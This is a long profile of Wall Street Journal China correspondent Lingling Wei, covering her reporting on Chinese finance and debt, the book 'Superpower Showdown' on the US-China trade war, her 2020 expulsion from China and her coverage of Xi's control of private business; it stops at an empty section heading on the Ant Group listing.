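# Lingling Wei: career and work of The Wall Street Journal's chief China correspondent

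## From Shanghai to the Journal's Beijing bureau

Lingling Wei is a Chinese-born American journalist who is The Wall Street Journal's chief China correspondent and writes its China newsletter. She worked in the paper's Beijing bureau from 2011 until 2020, when China expelled her along with other American reporters, and has covered the country from New York since then. *Lingling Wei*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, describes her field as China's political economy, with a focus on business, politics and relations with the United States.

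Political economy means the way political power and economic policy shape each other. In China the two are hard to separate. The Communist Party chooses the heads of the largest banks, so a decision to lend to a steel mill may reflect a judgment about credit, obedience to the Party, or both. The National Press Foundation defines Wei's beat a little more narrowly, as Beijing's policy-making process and its key decision makers. She came to it gradually, after covering American bankruptcies, subprime mortgages and a currency about which she had almost nothing to write.

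Wei has spent nearly all of her career at Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal and runs Dow Jones Newswires. Newswires sells continuous market and company news to traders, banks and other newsrooms. The two staffs work closely together. On ChinaFile's *WSJ* page, the Journal describes its China blog as the work of a single Dow Jones network of Newswires specialists and newspaper reporters. Wei's move from the wire to the paper in 2008 was therefore more like a transfer than a change of employer.

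### Fudan, Pudong and New York

Wei comes from a farm province in southeastern China, according to Porchlight Books' *About Lingling Wei*. In a January 2026 interview on China Considered, a podcast of Stanford's Hoover Institution (2026), she told the host, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, that her mother had picked both her major and her profession. Her mother was an army doctor who had always wanted to be a journalist. Wei was good at English and Chinese but bad at math, which limited her options.

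She studied at Fudan University in Shanghai in the 1990s. Some of her teachers were working or retired American journalists who lectured there through the Fulbright program, the US government's academic exchange scheme. She learned from them about Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, the Washington Post reporters who investigated Watergate, according to The Wire China's *Lingling Wei*. Fudan had also just used American government money to open a Center for American Studies, where students could read the Journal and the New York Times. The copies arrived weeks late, but Wei and her classmates read them voraciously, as much for the writing and storytelling as for the news. She credits much of her career to that period. She told Economy that without Deng Xiaoping's opening of the country, and the fairly stable relations with Washington that went with it, she would probably be a typist at some newspaper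 in Beijing.

Her first job was at a subsidiary of China Daily, the state-owned English-language newspaper. She covered Pudong, the district across the river from old Shanghai that officials hoped to turn into China's Wall Street. Wei also wrote about laid-off textile workers who were struggling to find new jobs, but her editors killed those stories. She points out that this was an open time compared with today, but she told the Hoover Institution that she was still a journalist only "to the extent the government allows you to be". She wanted to work like the foreign correspondents she met in Shanghai, who were investigating the same official policies and finding the side that the public had not heard about.

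Her editor, who had come to regard her as a bit of a troublemaker, suggested graduate school abroad. Economy joked that the editor may have hoped she would stay there, and Wei happily agreed. Wei is the only source for these episodes, and her account may have changed in the retelling over almost thirty years. The substance is plausible, since state factories were cutting very large numbers of workers in the late 1990s and a state-owned newspaper had little reason to dwell on what became of them.

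Wei went to New York University on a scholarship in 1999 and earned a master's degree in journalism there in 2000. She says she already wanted to return to China as a correspondent for the Journal, and thought she had to earn the right by practicing journalism in America first.

Wei's path from Shanghai to the Journal's Beijing bureau took about a decade. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lingling Wei*, a speaker biography from her Beijing years, she worked for Dow Jones Newswires from 2001 to 2007, on beats that included bankruptcy, accounting and the Wall Street brokerages. These beats had nothing to do with China, but they were useful preparation because much of her work in Beijing would also involve finding out who owed money to whom and whether the books showed it.

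In 2007 the Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) gave her an award for her coverage of subprime mortgages, the home loans to borrowers with weak credit whose defaults set off the American housing crisis. She was also a finalist that year for a Loeb award, a leading American prize for business journalism, in enterprise reporting, which covers stories that reporters find themselves rather than take from announcements. In 2008 she joined the Journal in New York to cover real estate, as losses on American property were hurting banks around the world. Early in 2011, newly a US citizen, she got the job she had wanted since Fudan.

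### The renminbi assignment

Officials in Beijing did not quite know how to classify Wei, and their first question was always whether she was sure she wasn't a researcher. Chinese rules allow foreign news bureaus to hire Chinese citizens as assistants and researchers but not as accredited correspondents. Wei was from China, but she held an American passport and worked as a correspondent.

Her first assignment was the globalization of the renminbi, China's currency. Wei and some of her editors believed that China was about to open its financial system to the world and become more like the United States. But by her account, she arrived to find she had nothing to write about. She estimates that she wrote one or two currency stories a year.

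The Journal's China bureau chief, Andy Brown, explained to her why. For a currency to circulate widely abroad, foreigners have to be able to buy it, invest it in something worth holding, and take their money out when they like. A country that permits this has opened its capital account, which covers investment and lending across its borders but not trade in goods. China kept its capital account mostly shut. The government held down the interest that banks could pay on deposits. Savers accepted the low return because they had few other places to put their money, and the state banks could then lend cheaply to the companies and projects that officials favored. If savers could move their money to Hong Kong or New York, the banks would have to pay them more to keep it, and the cheap credit would end. The government would also find it harder to manage the exchange rate while setting its own interest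 rates, since money would flow in or out whenever the two were at odds. The currency reform, which Wei had taken for a technical matter, was therefore political, because freer capital flows would have upended the party's whole model, which she calls "control-centered".

Wei describes herself at this point as "so naive", which is a little harsh. Chinese leaders had said they intended to open up cross-border capital flows within a few years, and the central bank was loosening some of its controls on the currency. But they meant a limited opening. In December 2012 Zhou Xiaochuan, the central bank's governor and the best-known advocate of the reform, warned against taking it to mean a free currency with "zero financial supervision". He indicated that capital controls would stay even as the yuan became more convertible. By then Wei knew enough to report that remark with some understanding of it.

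With so little currency news, she moved on to the financial sector, then to the wider economy, and later to where politics and business meet. These stages overlapped more than her account suggests. By the end of October 2011, within her first year, she was already writing about a reshuffle of China's financial regulators and what it meant for the central bank.

### The Jiang Jianqing story

When Economy asked her for a story from those years that she was proud of, Wei chose one about Jiang Jianqing, the chairman of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), who did not get a promotion. Xi Jinping had just taken over the party, and most of the attention was on who was moving up. Wei wrote the story with Bob Davis, a veteran Journal reporter with whom she had begun working in 2011 and whom she calls her mentor.

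On paper, Jiang was an obvious candidate to run the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Zhou Xin recounts in *The ex-coal miner who led ICBC out of the dark ages* that nearly half of ICBC's loans were risky in 1999, and that the bank was in effect insolvent until it offloaded a large part of them. A decade later it was the largest bank in the world by market value and profit, with assets of more than $1.4 trillion, according to McKinsey's *A Chinese view of governance and the financial crisis*. The central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, was close to the usual retirement age of 65, and as the change of leadership began, the South China Morning Post described Jiang as the favorite to succeed him.

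The party congress of November 2012 ended that by choosing a new Central Committee without Jiang. The party fills its top posts from this body of 205 senior members. In *Tough tasks await next PBOC head*, Ruan calls membership a prerequisite for running the central bank. The three contenders she lists, Xiao Gang of Bank of China and two financial regulators, had all just won seats.

The Journal posted the article, *For a Top Chinese Banker, Profits Hinder Political Rise*, at about noon, China time, on Tuesday, February 19, 2013. Sinocism (2013), a newsletter for China specialists, ran the opening the next day. It describes how Jiang had built the most profitable state-owned bank in China, which had more assets than any other bank in the world and was the first Chinese bank to get permission to take over a chain of retail branches in the United States. But he was the only one of the four biggest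 banks' chairmen to miss promotion at the congress, and this had "badly weakened" his chances of running the central bank or taking another ministerial-level post.

A Chinese translation went up about two hours after the English text. By six that evening the authorities had blocked both, according to the Journal's own report, cited by Roush (2013) in *China censors WSJ story*. A link on the Journal's account at Sina Weibo, the Chinese microblog service, was also blocked. The explanation was presumably the sensitive part, since anyone in China could look up who sat on the Central Committee.

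In 2009, the party asked the state banks to lend heavily to carry China through the global downturn. Wei and Davis (2013) reported in *China Set to Keep Central-Bank Head in Place*, a second article that appeared within days of the first, that some party and banking officials thought ICBC had not raised its lending enough and that this had helped to stall the political career of Jiang, its chairman. A bank that lends in a hurry, on instruction, during a slump is likely to make loans that will not be repaid. A chairman who holds off protects his bank's profits and keeps its default rate down, but the people who gave the instruction may see his caution as disobedience.

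The point is clearer when Jiang is compared with Xiao Gang. Xiao's Bank of China was the least profitable of the four banks in the first nine months of 2012, and it had increased lending the most aggressively in 2009. Xiao got his seat on the Central Committee, and in February 2013 officials told Wei and Davis that he was in line to run the central bank.

Thirteen years later, Wei told the Hoover Institution that the article had said Jiang would not become governor because he had run ICBC well commercially but "didn't do X and Y and Z politically". The article's opening said only that his chances had weakened. Jiang never got the job, so the difference matters little. Wei said reporting the story was "eye-opening" because it showed her that a banker's future depended on political connections and on whether he had followed his party boss's orders, rather than on profits.

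This account of Jiang and Xiao is persuasive, but it relies on unnamed officials to explain a decision that the people who made it never explained, and Jiang may have had other handicaps. Zhou Xiaochuan's case, in the second article, fits the lesson less well. He too had lost his place on the Central Committee, and he had turned 65 in January, yet the leadership was preparing to keep him. Officials cited continuity in financial policy, and the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff told the reporters that Zhou was "not easy to replace", so expertise clearly still mattered. Zhou also had political backing. A party official said that the former leader Jiang Zemin, who had worked for Zhou's father early in his career, supported the move behind the scenes. To get around the retirement rules, officials were looking for an extra title that would give Zhou "national" standing, probably a vice chairmanship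 of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body.

Economy summed up the Jiang story as "the red versus the expert", a Mao-era phrase for the choice between loyalty and competence. Wei agreed, adding that technocrats have almost vanished from the highest level under Xi. She may well be right, but the lending order of 2009 came three years before Xi took over the party, so the test that Jiang failed predates Xi's rule.

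Most of the second article proved correct in March 2013. Zhou kept his post and received the vice chairmanship, as ChinaFile's *New Hands Take the Financial Regulation Wheel* confirms. But Xiao went to the securities regulator. Wei and Davis had expected him to become party secretary and heir apparent at the central bank, though they had passed on their sources' warning that the plan could change at the last minute. Reporting on decisions before they are final will sometimes be wrong for this reason.

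### Debt and the making of policy

Wei spent much of her time in Beijing on China's debts, a subject that grew out of the lending drive of 2009. The debts kept growing after the emergency had passed, and a good part of that growth was hard to see. The issue of Sinocism that carried the Jiang article also linked to an item on chengtou bonds, which companies set up by local governments sell to pay for roads and other public works. These bonds made up around a quarter of all outstanding corporate bonds in China. They were formally company debts, but investors tended to assume that a city or province would back them.

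Wei and Davis had found disagreement at the top of the financial system over a related kind of borrowing, known as "shadow banking." Ordinary Chinese could earn far more by putting their savings into informal lending schemes than into a bank account. Xiao had called for tighter regulation and likened these schemes to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid with later investors' money. Zhou thought shadow banking was inevitable as banks developed. Some economists thought it could help weaken the government's control over interest rates without a formal decision to give up that control. The same control had been an obstacle in Wei's renminbi stories, and officials who agreed that it should loosen could still disagree widely about how much risk to accept in the process.

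Her later work in Beijing covered both themes. The Wire China lists China's "massive debt problems" and the tightening of state control over the economy among her main subjects, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography mentions a series of behind-the-scenes stories on how Beijing makes policy. In 2016 the Overseas Press Club, an association of foreign correspondents in New York, cited her for best international business reporting. In 2017 the Society of Publishers in Asia, which runs a regional journalism competition, shortlisted her for Journalist of the Year. The Wire China's sentence about the 2017 honor is missing a few words and could suggest that she won, but the Chamber's biography clearly identifies her as a finalist. Both honors came during the years of her debt and policy-making coverage, though neither biography ties them to a particular article.

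The Journal also featured her in "Face of Real News", a campaign to promote its journalism. By then she was leading a team of reporters in Beijing who covered the whole economy, and Davis was working from Washington. One of them was therefore in each capital when the tariff dispute between the United States and China broke out in 2018.

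## The trade war and "Superpower Showdown"

The trade war is the series of tariffs and counter-measures that the United States and China have imposed on each other since 2018. Dotson (2019), in *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks?*, dates its start to January 2018, when the Trump administration put tariffs on solar panels and washing machines. Washington complained of stolen intellectual property, subsidies to Chinese industry and barriers to foreign companies. At a summit in Argentina in December 2018, Trump and Xi agreed to pause the trade war and settle the core of a deal within 90 days, according to Asia Society's *To Deal, or Not to Deal*. The talks broke down in the spring of 2019, and new tariffs followed that summer. In January 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One agreement, in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two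 years. The trade war resumed in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

### Reporting from both capitals

Davis had covered relations with China since the start of the Clinton administration, according to China Books Review's *Bob Davis*. He had also run the Journal's bureaus in Brussels and Latin America and was part of a team that won a Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the Russian financial crisis. UC San Diego's *Bob Davis* gives his years in Beijing as 2011 to 2014, so he and Wei were in the same city when they wrote about ICBC's chairman. They kept working together after he left, with Wei broadly working on the Chinese officials and Davis on the Americans.

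In a June 2020 interview with AmCham China, the American business chamber in Beijing, Davis said he always told reporters abroad not to cover Washington from afar, and told those in Washington to send their China articles to the China bureau. He said it was easy to talk to a few economists and form a view, but that view was not necessarily informed.

*How China Systematically Pries Technology From U.S. Companies* (Wei and Davis, September 2018), one of their early trade-war articles, covered the American complaint that mattered most to business. It described the case of DuPont, a chemical company that suspected a former Chinese partner of infringing its patents and took the dispute to arbitration in China. During the arbitration, Chinese antitrust authorities opened an investigation into DuPont and raided its Shanghai office. The authorities reportedly told the company it could resolve the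 investigation by dropping its case.

That last detail matters most because, without the instruction to drop the patent dispute, the antitrust raid could have been a coincidence. Companies rarely discuss such incidents openly because they still have to do business in China. In February 2020, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Egregious Cases of Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* listed DuPont first, citing only the Journal article for the case. The committee kept "reportedly" in its summary of the facts but dropped it when concluding that China "weaponizes antitrust".

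Wei and Davis were also on the Journal team that won the New York Press Club's newspaper prize for business reporting for "Trump's Trade Turmoil" (*2019 Awards Release*, 2019). The other four reporters were Jesse Newman, Jacob M. Schlesinger, Andrew Tangel and Josh Zumbrun.

The value of having a reporter in each capital is clearest in *China Talks in New Phase*, a May 2019 article in which Wei and Davis explained why Beijing had suddenly hardened its position. A week earlier, most people had expected the negotiators to close a deal. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *Why China decided to play hardball in trade talks* (2019).

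Trump had been pressing the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Officials in Beijing took this as a sign that he thought the American economy was weaker than he admitted, and would therefore settle for less. They particularly noticed an April 30 tweet in which he criticized the Fed and praised China's stimulus policies. The reporters pointed out that the inference was poor, since the economy had grown at an annualized rate of 3.2% in the first quarter and unemployment was at its lowest in nearly 50 years.

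The Washington half of the article shows a similar mistake. Trump's officials thought they had made clear that they were tired of talking and wanted specific commitments to change Chinese laws. His acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, had just told a conference in Los Angeles that the talks "won't go on forever". But at the same conference, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said they were "getting into the final laps". A reporter working only in Washington would have had a good story about China going back on its word, but might never have learned that Beijing thought it was responding to an American retreat.

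For the central claim, Wei and Davis relied on unnamed people "familiar with the thinking of the Chinese side" and supported it with named analysts. Among them was Mei Xinyu of a think tank affiliated with China's Commerce Ministry, who explained the reasoning about interest rates. Such sources can describe official thinking without having been present at the discussions. *Frustration, Miscalculation*, a follow-up by Wei, Salama and colleagues (2019) published within days, used sources closer to the discussions. Chinese officials with knowledge of the decision-making described Xi and his advisers in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, discussing how to respond to Trump's tariff increase. The Chinese had even considered skipping the next round of talks.

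### The book and its argument

By then the two were already writing a book. They began in earnest in April 2019 with a December deadline, and wrote a 6,000-word chapter every two weeks while still covering the news. When they got the preliminary book deal, they had expected the trade war to be over by the summer. Davis told Publishers Weekly that the hardest part was "writing a book when we had no idea how it all would end."

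HarperCollins published Davis and Wei's *Superpower Showdown* in June 2020 and promoted it with the boast that they had more access to decision makers in Washington and Beijing than anyone else. Their research consisted of hundreds of interviews over seven years with government and business officials in both countries. The book begins with China's economic rise in the 1980s and ends with the trade deal of January 2020.

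Much of the book is about American business, which did more than any other group to bring the two economies together. Bill Clinton ran for president as a harsh critic of China's human-rights record, but in office he built close economic ties with Beijing. Boeing, General Electric, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG all wanted the Chinese market. To get Congress to approve the terms on which China would join the World Trade Organization, companies mounted what was then the most expensive lobbying campaign ever. So many of them wanted to be China's chief advocate that they had to form a committee to coordinate their efforts.

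Beijing then lost these allies, largely through its own actions. In *CLM Insights Interview with Bob Davis and Lingling Wei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2020), Wei traced this to the 2008 financial crisis, which convinced Chinese leaders that their state-led model was prevailing over America's. After 2012, Xi strengthened state companies further. Officials made many demands of foreign firms, believing that few could afford to leave. When the trade war came, Beijing asked well-connected friends such as Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone to rally business leaders, but found that they no longer had the influence or did not want to use it.

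It is less certain how much this changed the outcome. Davis said in the same interview that Schwarzman and others warned Trump that his policies could batter the stock market, and that Trump sometimes backed off. But he was determined to use tariffs, and there was "little business could do to convince him otherwise". A friendlier business lobby might have softened the trade war but probably could not have stopped it.

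*Superpower Showdown* mainly argues that each side misread the other and overestimated its own leverage. Wei told Axios (*WSJ reporters publish insider's view of U.S.-China trade relationship*, 2020) that the biggest thing the Chinese missed was how far opinion in Washington had turned against them, among Democrats as well as Republicans. At first they thought the dispute was purely about trade. Liu He, the vice premier who led the talks for Xi, came to Washington in early 2018 with an offer that Beijing considered unprecedented, but the Americans barely noticed it. The American side was also in disarray, with Mnuchin, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer each taking the lead at different times and pursuing different aims.

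A real conflict underlay the misjudgments. Davis and Wei put the fear that China would overtake the United States in technology "at the heart" of the trade war, and they saw China's state-led economy as a challenge to the Western model. The two explanations have different implications for diplomacy, which can correct a misreading but can do little about a clash of systems. The misreadings explain well why the talks collapsed when they did, but the clash of systems better explains why the eventual agreement left so much out.

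### The draft that Beijing rejected

Both explanations apply to an episode from April 2019. Xi took the draft agreement to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders. Three of the other members, all close allies of his, rejected it as too favorable to the United States. They objected above all to a requirement that China change specific laws by certain dates or face tariffs. Wei said that signing such a text would have made Xi look weak and given his enemies something to use against him. Xi was also having doubts, because the Chinese economy was recovering and he thought delay would work in his favor. Nobody in the leadership foresaw how Washington would react.

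Other reporters confirmed the outcome at the time. Nakazawa (2019), in *How Xi Jinping's colleagues rejected an 'unequal' trade deal*, reported that China cut the draft from 150 pages to 105 before sending it back in early May. According to The Week's *China isn't playing nice in the trade talks, U.S. officials insist*, Reuters found that in all seven chapters China had deleted its commitments to change laws.

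The count inside the committee is harder to check because its meetings are secret. Three members out of seven are also not a majority. Wei calls Xi the "Chairman of Everything", and it is hard to believe that three allies could have stopped him from signing if he had wanted to. His own doubts probably mattered at least as much as theirs. Even so, the book's account improves on the May 2019 article, which explained Beijing's hard line mostly by its reading of Trump. The book adds the domestic risk to Xi, which would have existed even if Beijing had read Trump correctly.

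Phase One dropped the demand that had caused the trouble. Davis told China Leadership Monitor that the agreement had strong language on intellectual property but no commitment to change specific laws or eliminate subsidies. He thought the purchase targets had been unrealistic even before the pandemic, and that Beijing could meet them only by ordering state companies to buy more, which would strengthen the companies Washington wanted to rein in. China bought none of the additional U.S. exports the deal called for, the economist Chad Bown said in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*. According to Wei, many market-minded people in China had hoped that Trump would force economic reforms, as foreign pressure had done in the past, but his tactics instead helped Xi tighten the party's control.

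### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting, and those with reservations wanted more interpretation. A 2020 Publishers Weekly review called the book "required reading for anyone concerned about America's economic future". Its reviewer thought a potentially dry subject came to life through portraits of the main players and the authors' family histories, including that of Davis's father, a factory owner who faced Asian competition. Axios recommended the book for its behind-the-scenes detail, especially its account of what Xi was doing when he vanished from public view for two weeks in 2012. Ananth Krishnan's review in The Hindu was headed "The end of the affair".

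Robert Wihtol, a former China director of the Asian Development Bank, wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Book review* that the authors had "done their homework". He valued their evidence that Chinese leaders disagree among themselves, which outsiders seldom see. John West, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, called the book a superb first draft of history, but after more than 400 pages he wanted more analysis and some idea of what might come next. His criticism seems fair, though the authors do end with policy options for the next president, and they finished writing within weeks of the deal.

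The most serious criticism came from the historian Adam Tooze in the London Review of Books. He accepted the account of business lobbying in *Superpower Showdown* but thought that the book, like two others under review, set aside politics and security. Davis and Wei acknowledged that security hawks had a voice in the White House, but insisted that Trump himself cared about headlines and the stock market. Tooze replied that much of the American elite worried about China because economic growth had made the Chinese state so powerful, and that this worry had nothing to do with trade deficits or factory jobs.

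Tooze is right that a history built around trade negotiations will tend to make trade look like the cause. His criticism fits Trump less well, because Trump did keep looking for a deal. Davis has since given security more weight. He retired from the Journal in 2022 and later published a collection of interviews with people who made American policy on China. In a podcast interview (Kuo, 2025, *Transcript*), he said that officials from the first Bush administration had reminded him that engagement with China was originally "all about national security". The CIA had taught Chinese military personnel to read signals from Soviet missiles.

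### The warning of a new cold war

The book's subtitle warns of a new cold war. Davis told Publishers Weekly that he and Wei saw the United States and China heading for a "hostile separation", defined mainly by economics and technology, with an element of ideological competition. They considered a complete break, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, a fantasy because American companies had too much invested in China. In September 2020 Davis predicted that the two countries would go on disengaging no matter who was in the White House. Wei thought China was already past the point of no return.

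Events in 2025 support much of this. When Trump raised tariffs again that April, China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers have trouble getting elsewhere. Wei told the Hoover Institution that this was a turning point. She said the Chinese had been tentative in the first trade war, when Liu He still wanted to mend the relationship, but now felt like equals and were willing to use their strongest weapon. The dispute flared up again in October after some months of calm (Sedensky, 2025, *'It's sort of like a divorce'*). Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to what Geopolitical Economy Report describes as a one-year truce, with Washington lifting most of the measures it had imposed since April.

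In January 2026, Wei herself described the situation as a "tactical pause" in which both governments wanted to avoid another round of escalation while they made themselves less dependent on each other. A senior Chinese policy adviser had told her that China was putting its economy on a "war footing" to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. When she compared the process to a managed divorce, Economy suggested "separation" instead, and Wei agreed.

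The term "cold war" still only partly describes U.S.-China relations. The White House had decided to let Nvidia sell fairly advanced chips to China, over objections in Congress, and it is hard to imagine a similar sale to the Soviet Union. Boeing aircraft and farm goods were again among the likely items for a summit between Trump and Xi, and Wei expected little more than purchases of that kind. She said "Who's talking about that anymore" about earlier American demands for market access and changes to China's economic model, which were at the center of her reporting with Davis.

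## Expulsion in 2020 and the Pulitzer finalist coverage

The Phase One agreement of January 2020 did not ease a separate dispute over journalists. Within about two months of the signing, the United States had cut the staff of Chinese state media in the country, and China had expelled Wei and most of the other Americans reporting for three newspapers.

### The order of March 2020

On February 3 the Journal's opinion section published a column headlined "China Is the Real Sick Man of Asia". The phrase dates from the decades around 1900, when European powers and Japan exploited a weakened China, and the headline caused widespread anger there. The Foreign Ministry called the column racist and wanted an apology. On February 18, during the dispute, the US State Department designated five Chinese state outlets as "foreign missions", requiring them to report their staff and property as embassies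 do. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Axios (*Pompeo says new China media restrictions "long overdue"*, 2020) that the Communist Party clearly controlled them.

The next day China revoked the press credentials of three Journal reporters, deputy bureau chief Josh Chin, Chao Deng and Philip Wen. They had five days to leave, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China expels 3 Wall Street Journal journalists over opinion headline* (2020). The ministry cited the column, and Wu (2020) reported in *China revokes three Wall Street Journal reporters' credentials* that the paper had declined to apologize. But the Journal's news and opinion departments are separate, so the three had no part in the headline. The timing suggests that the American designation was also a factor.

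On March 2 Washington capped the number of Chinese citizens working for the state outlets at 100, down from about 160. Xinhua, the main news agency, could keep 59 and the broadcaster CGTN 30. China Daily, whose subsidiary had given Wei her first job, could keep nine. At the briefing on Pompeo's *Institution of a Personnel Cap on Designated PRC Media Entities* (2020), State Department officials would not call this an expulsion, because the cap applied to employers and not to anyone's visa. When reporters objected that people whose visas depended on their jobs would have to go home, one official conceded that this was "certainly a possibility".

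China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied on March 18 with *China Takes Countermeasures Against Restrictive Measures on Chinese Media Agencies* (2020). The order applied to American citizens at the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post whose press credentials were due to expire before the end of the year. They had four days to notify the ministry and ten days to hand back their press cards. They could no longer work as journalists anywhere in China, including Hong Kong and Macao. The three papers, along with Time and Voice of America, also had to declare their staff, finances, operations and real estate in China.

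The condition about expiry dates spared few people, because China issues press credentials for twelve months at most and had recently given some correspondents as little as one month. Only credentials issued since January could run into 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *China banishes US journalists* (2020) called the expulsion the largest of foreign journalists in the post-Mao era. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China first estimated that at least 13 people would have to leave. Its *FCCC Report on Media Freedom in 2020* (2022) said that at least 18 were expelled from the three papers in the first half of 2020.

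The order applied to Wei because she was an American citizen. She said in *Holding China Accountable*, a USC U.S.-China Institute podcast interview later in 2020, that she had become a citizen so that she could report from China.

### Beijing's reason and Wei's

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the order as reciprocal. Later in March, its *Reply to the Open Letter Co-Signed by Publishers* (2020) answered the three publishers with a list of American measures, including 29 visas that the ministry said Washington had denied to Chinese journalists since 2018. The reply rejected the suggestion that China was punishing the papers for their coronavirus coverage. But it also questioned whether some of the reporters had covered the epidemic faithfully, and it closed by telling the Journal that the paper still owed the Chinese people an apology. The ministry clearly objected to the coverage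 as well as to staff numbers.

In a June 2020 essay for the Journal, excerpted in Talking Biz News' *A WSJ reporter writes about being kicked out of China*, Wei recalled a Chinese official telling her, "It's not personal." But in January 2026 she told the Hoover Institution that she had later heard she was singled out for her critical coverage of the economy, its debt problems and especially the trade talks. She thought people were worried about someone like her "who actually could get inside of the system".

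Wei is the only source for the second account, and she did not say who told her. The order did not name any reporters. It applied to any American at the Journal whose credentials expired in 2020, even one who had never written anything critical.

Her account could still be true in a looser sense. Beijing singled out three newspapers, though 37 American news organizations had accredited reporters in China in mid-2019. The three papers' coverage may well have influenced that choice, although Wei's articles were only a small part of it. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China also found that the authorities used short-term visas to punish reporters whose work they disliked, and the order was certain to cover anyone at the three papers with short-term credentials.

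Officials had some reason to notice Wei in particular. She said they were sometimes less wary of being seen with her because she looked Chinese. For the same reason, some government spokespeople expected her to be more patriotic and more sympathetic to China's positions. Retaliation is enough to explain her expulsion, though her coverage may be why some officials were glad to see her go.

### The decision to continue

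Wei had not expected the expulsion, and she calls that period the most difficult of her life. She thought about resigning to stay near her parents, who were in their 70s. One of her first calls was to Bob Davis, who urged her not to do anything rash. It is not clear that resigning would have allowed her to stay, and when Economy asked, Wei said she didn't know. The order did not mention visas, but a former correspondent would presumably have needed some other permission to live in China.

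Her parents did not want her to stay in China on their account. Wei's grandfather had taken part in the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of 1934, and had spent 13 years with Mao. Her mother said that he had done what he believed in and that Wei should do the same. The Journal's editor in chief, other colleagues and some people at the rival New York Times also encouraged her to keep working for the paper, telling her that nothing would please the government more than her resignation.

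She moved to New York in May 2020 with her six-year-old son. China had closed its borders to holders of existing visas on March 28 because of the pandemic, so she could not count on coming back to visit.

Jonathan Cheng, the Journal's China bureau chief, said he had started with fifteen reporters and was down to four on the mainland. But a 2024 study by Matt DeButts and Jennifer Pan, summarized in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?*, found no significant change in the tone of articles, the diversity of sources or the number of China stories at the affected outlets. More shared bylines, digital tools and freelancers may have made up for the missing correspondents. However, counting published stories does not show how many went unreported because no correspondent was there.

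### The Pulitzer entry

The Journal's coverage of Xi during the rest of that year made its staff a finalist for the 2021 Pulitzer Prize in international reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page praises a deeply reported portrait of Xi and his "increasingly authoritarian control of the state, its economy, and politics", produced "even after the news organization was expelled from the country". The claim of expulsion is an exaggeration, since Cheng still had a small staff on the mainland, and Jeremy Page's profile of Xi, one of the nominated articles, has a Beijing dateline. The prize went to Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek of BuzzFeed News, who had used satellite images and interviews with former prisoners to identify the sites where China was detaining Muslims on a mass scale.

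The Journal's entry consisted of seven articles published between October 22 and December 31, 2020. Only one carries Wei's byline, a December 10 article on Xi's control of private business, which she wrote alone. Her colleagues covered subjects such as online nationalism, police surveillance of a man who had counted protests, and Europe's growing distrust of Beijing. Chao Deng, whom China had expelled in February, co-wrote the earliest article.

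### Xi and private business

Wei reported that Xi wanted private companies of all sizes to serve the state's goals. The government was placing more party officials inside them, denying credit to some and absorbing others into state-owned companies. In 2013 she and Davis had shown that state bankers could hurt their careers by putting profits ahead of the party's instructions, and Xi was now holding private entrepreneurs to much the same standard.

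Her strongest evidence concerned state firms' takeovers of private companies. "Mixed-ownership reform", a policy dating from the late 1990s, originally encouraged private investors to buy into state companies and make them more businesslike. Under Xi, state firms often bought into private ones instead. Company disclosures showed that such deals exceeded $20 billion in 2019, more than double the 2012 level.

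Beijing OriginWater, a sewage-treatment company, was her main example. Its founder, Wen Jianping, became a billionaire after it went public in 2010, then pledged his shares as security for loans to finance bigger projects. When Xi's government made companies cut their debt, the stock market fell, Wen's shares lost value and his lenders began calling in the loans. In 2018 the government also pulled back from a program of joint infrastructure projects with private investors, which left companies like his with unfinished work and debts coming due. A subsidiary of a big state contractor bought control of OriginWater for more than $440 million, and Wen's stake fell from 23% to around 10%. State-approved appointees replaced several longtime directors, and the company turned from the domestic market toward the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's overseas infrastructure program.

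The case is more ambiguous than the article's opening suggests. Wen had borrowed too much against his own shares, and his company might have needed a rescuer in any country. The other takeover Wei described, of a plastic-packaging company, also followed debt troubles. But government policy had helped cause Wen's difficulties, and after the takeover the state changed the company's purpose, which an ordinary rescuer would have had less reason to do. The state contractor called the deal an "alliance of the strong". Wen declined to comment, but Wei found an earlier interview in which he compared state companies to trees that would take more and more of the soil, water and sunlight from the shrubs.

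Her evidence on party committees is weaker. An electronics maker in Dongguan told her it had formed its first committee that October because the government required it. The five members were existing employees who planned to study official policies and Xi's speeches. But to show that such committees often overrule managers, Wei cited Baowu, the country's largest steel producer, whose committee had revised 16 of about 137 proposals over two years and rejected others. Baowu is state-owned, so its example is limited evidence of how much power committees have in private companies.

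Wei based most of this on company filings, official notices and people who gave their names, but she relied on unnamed officials close to the leadership to explain Xi's motives. They said he had been open to market reforms until 2015, when a stock-market collapse embarrassed him and a freer yuan alarmed the public. By their account, the currency reform that Wei had gone to Beijing to cover helped turn him against markets. The article also included officials' view that Xi did not intend to crush entrepreneurs.

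### The halted Ant Group listing

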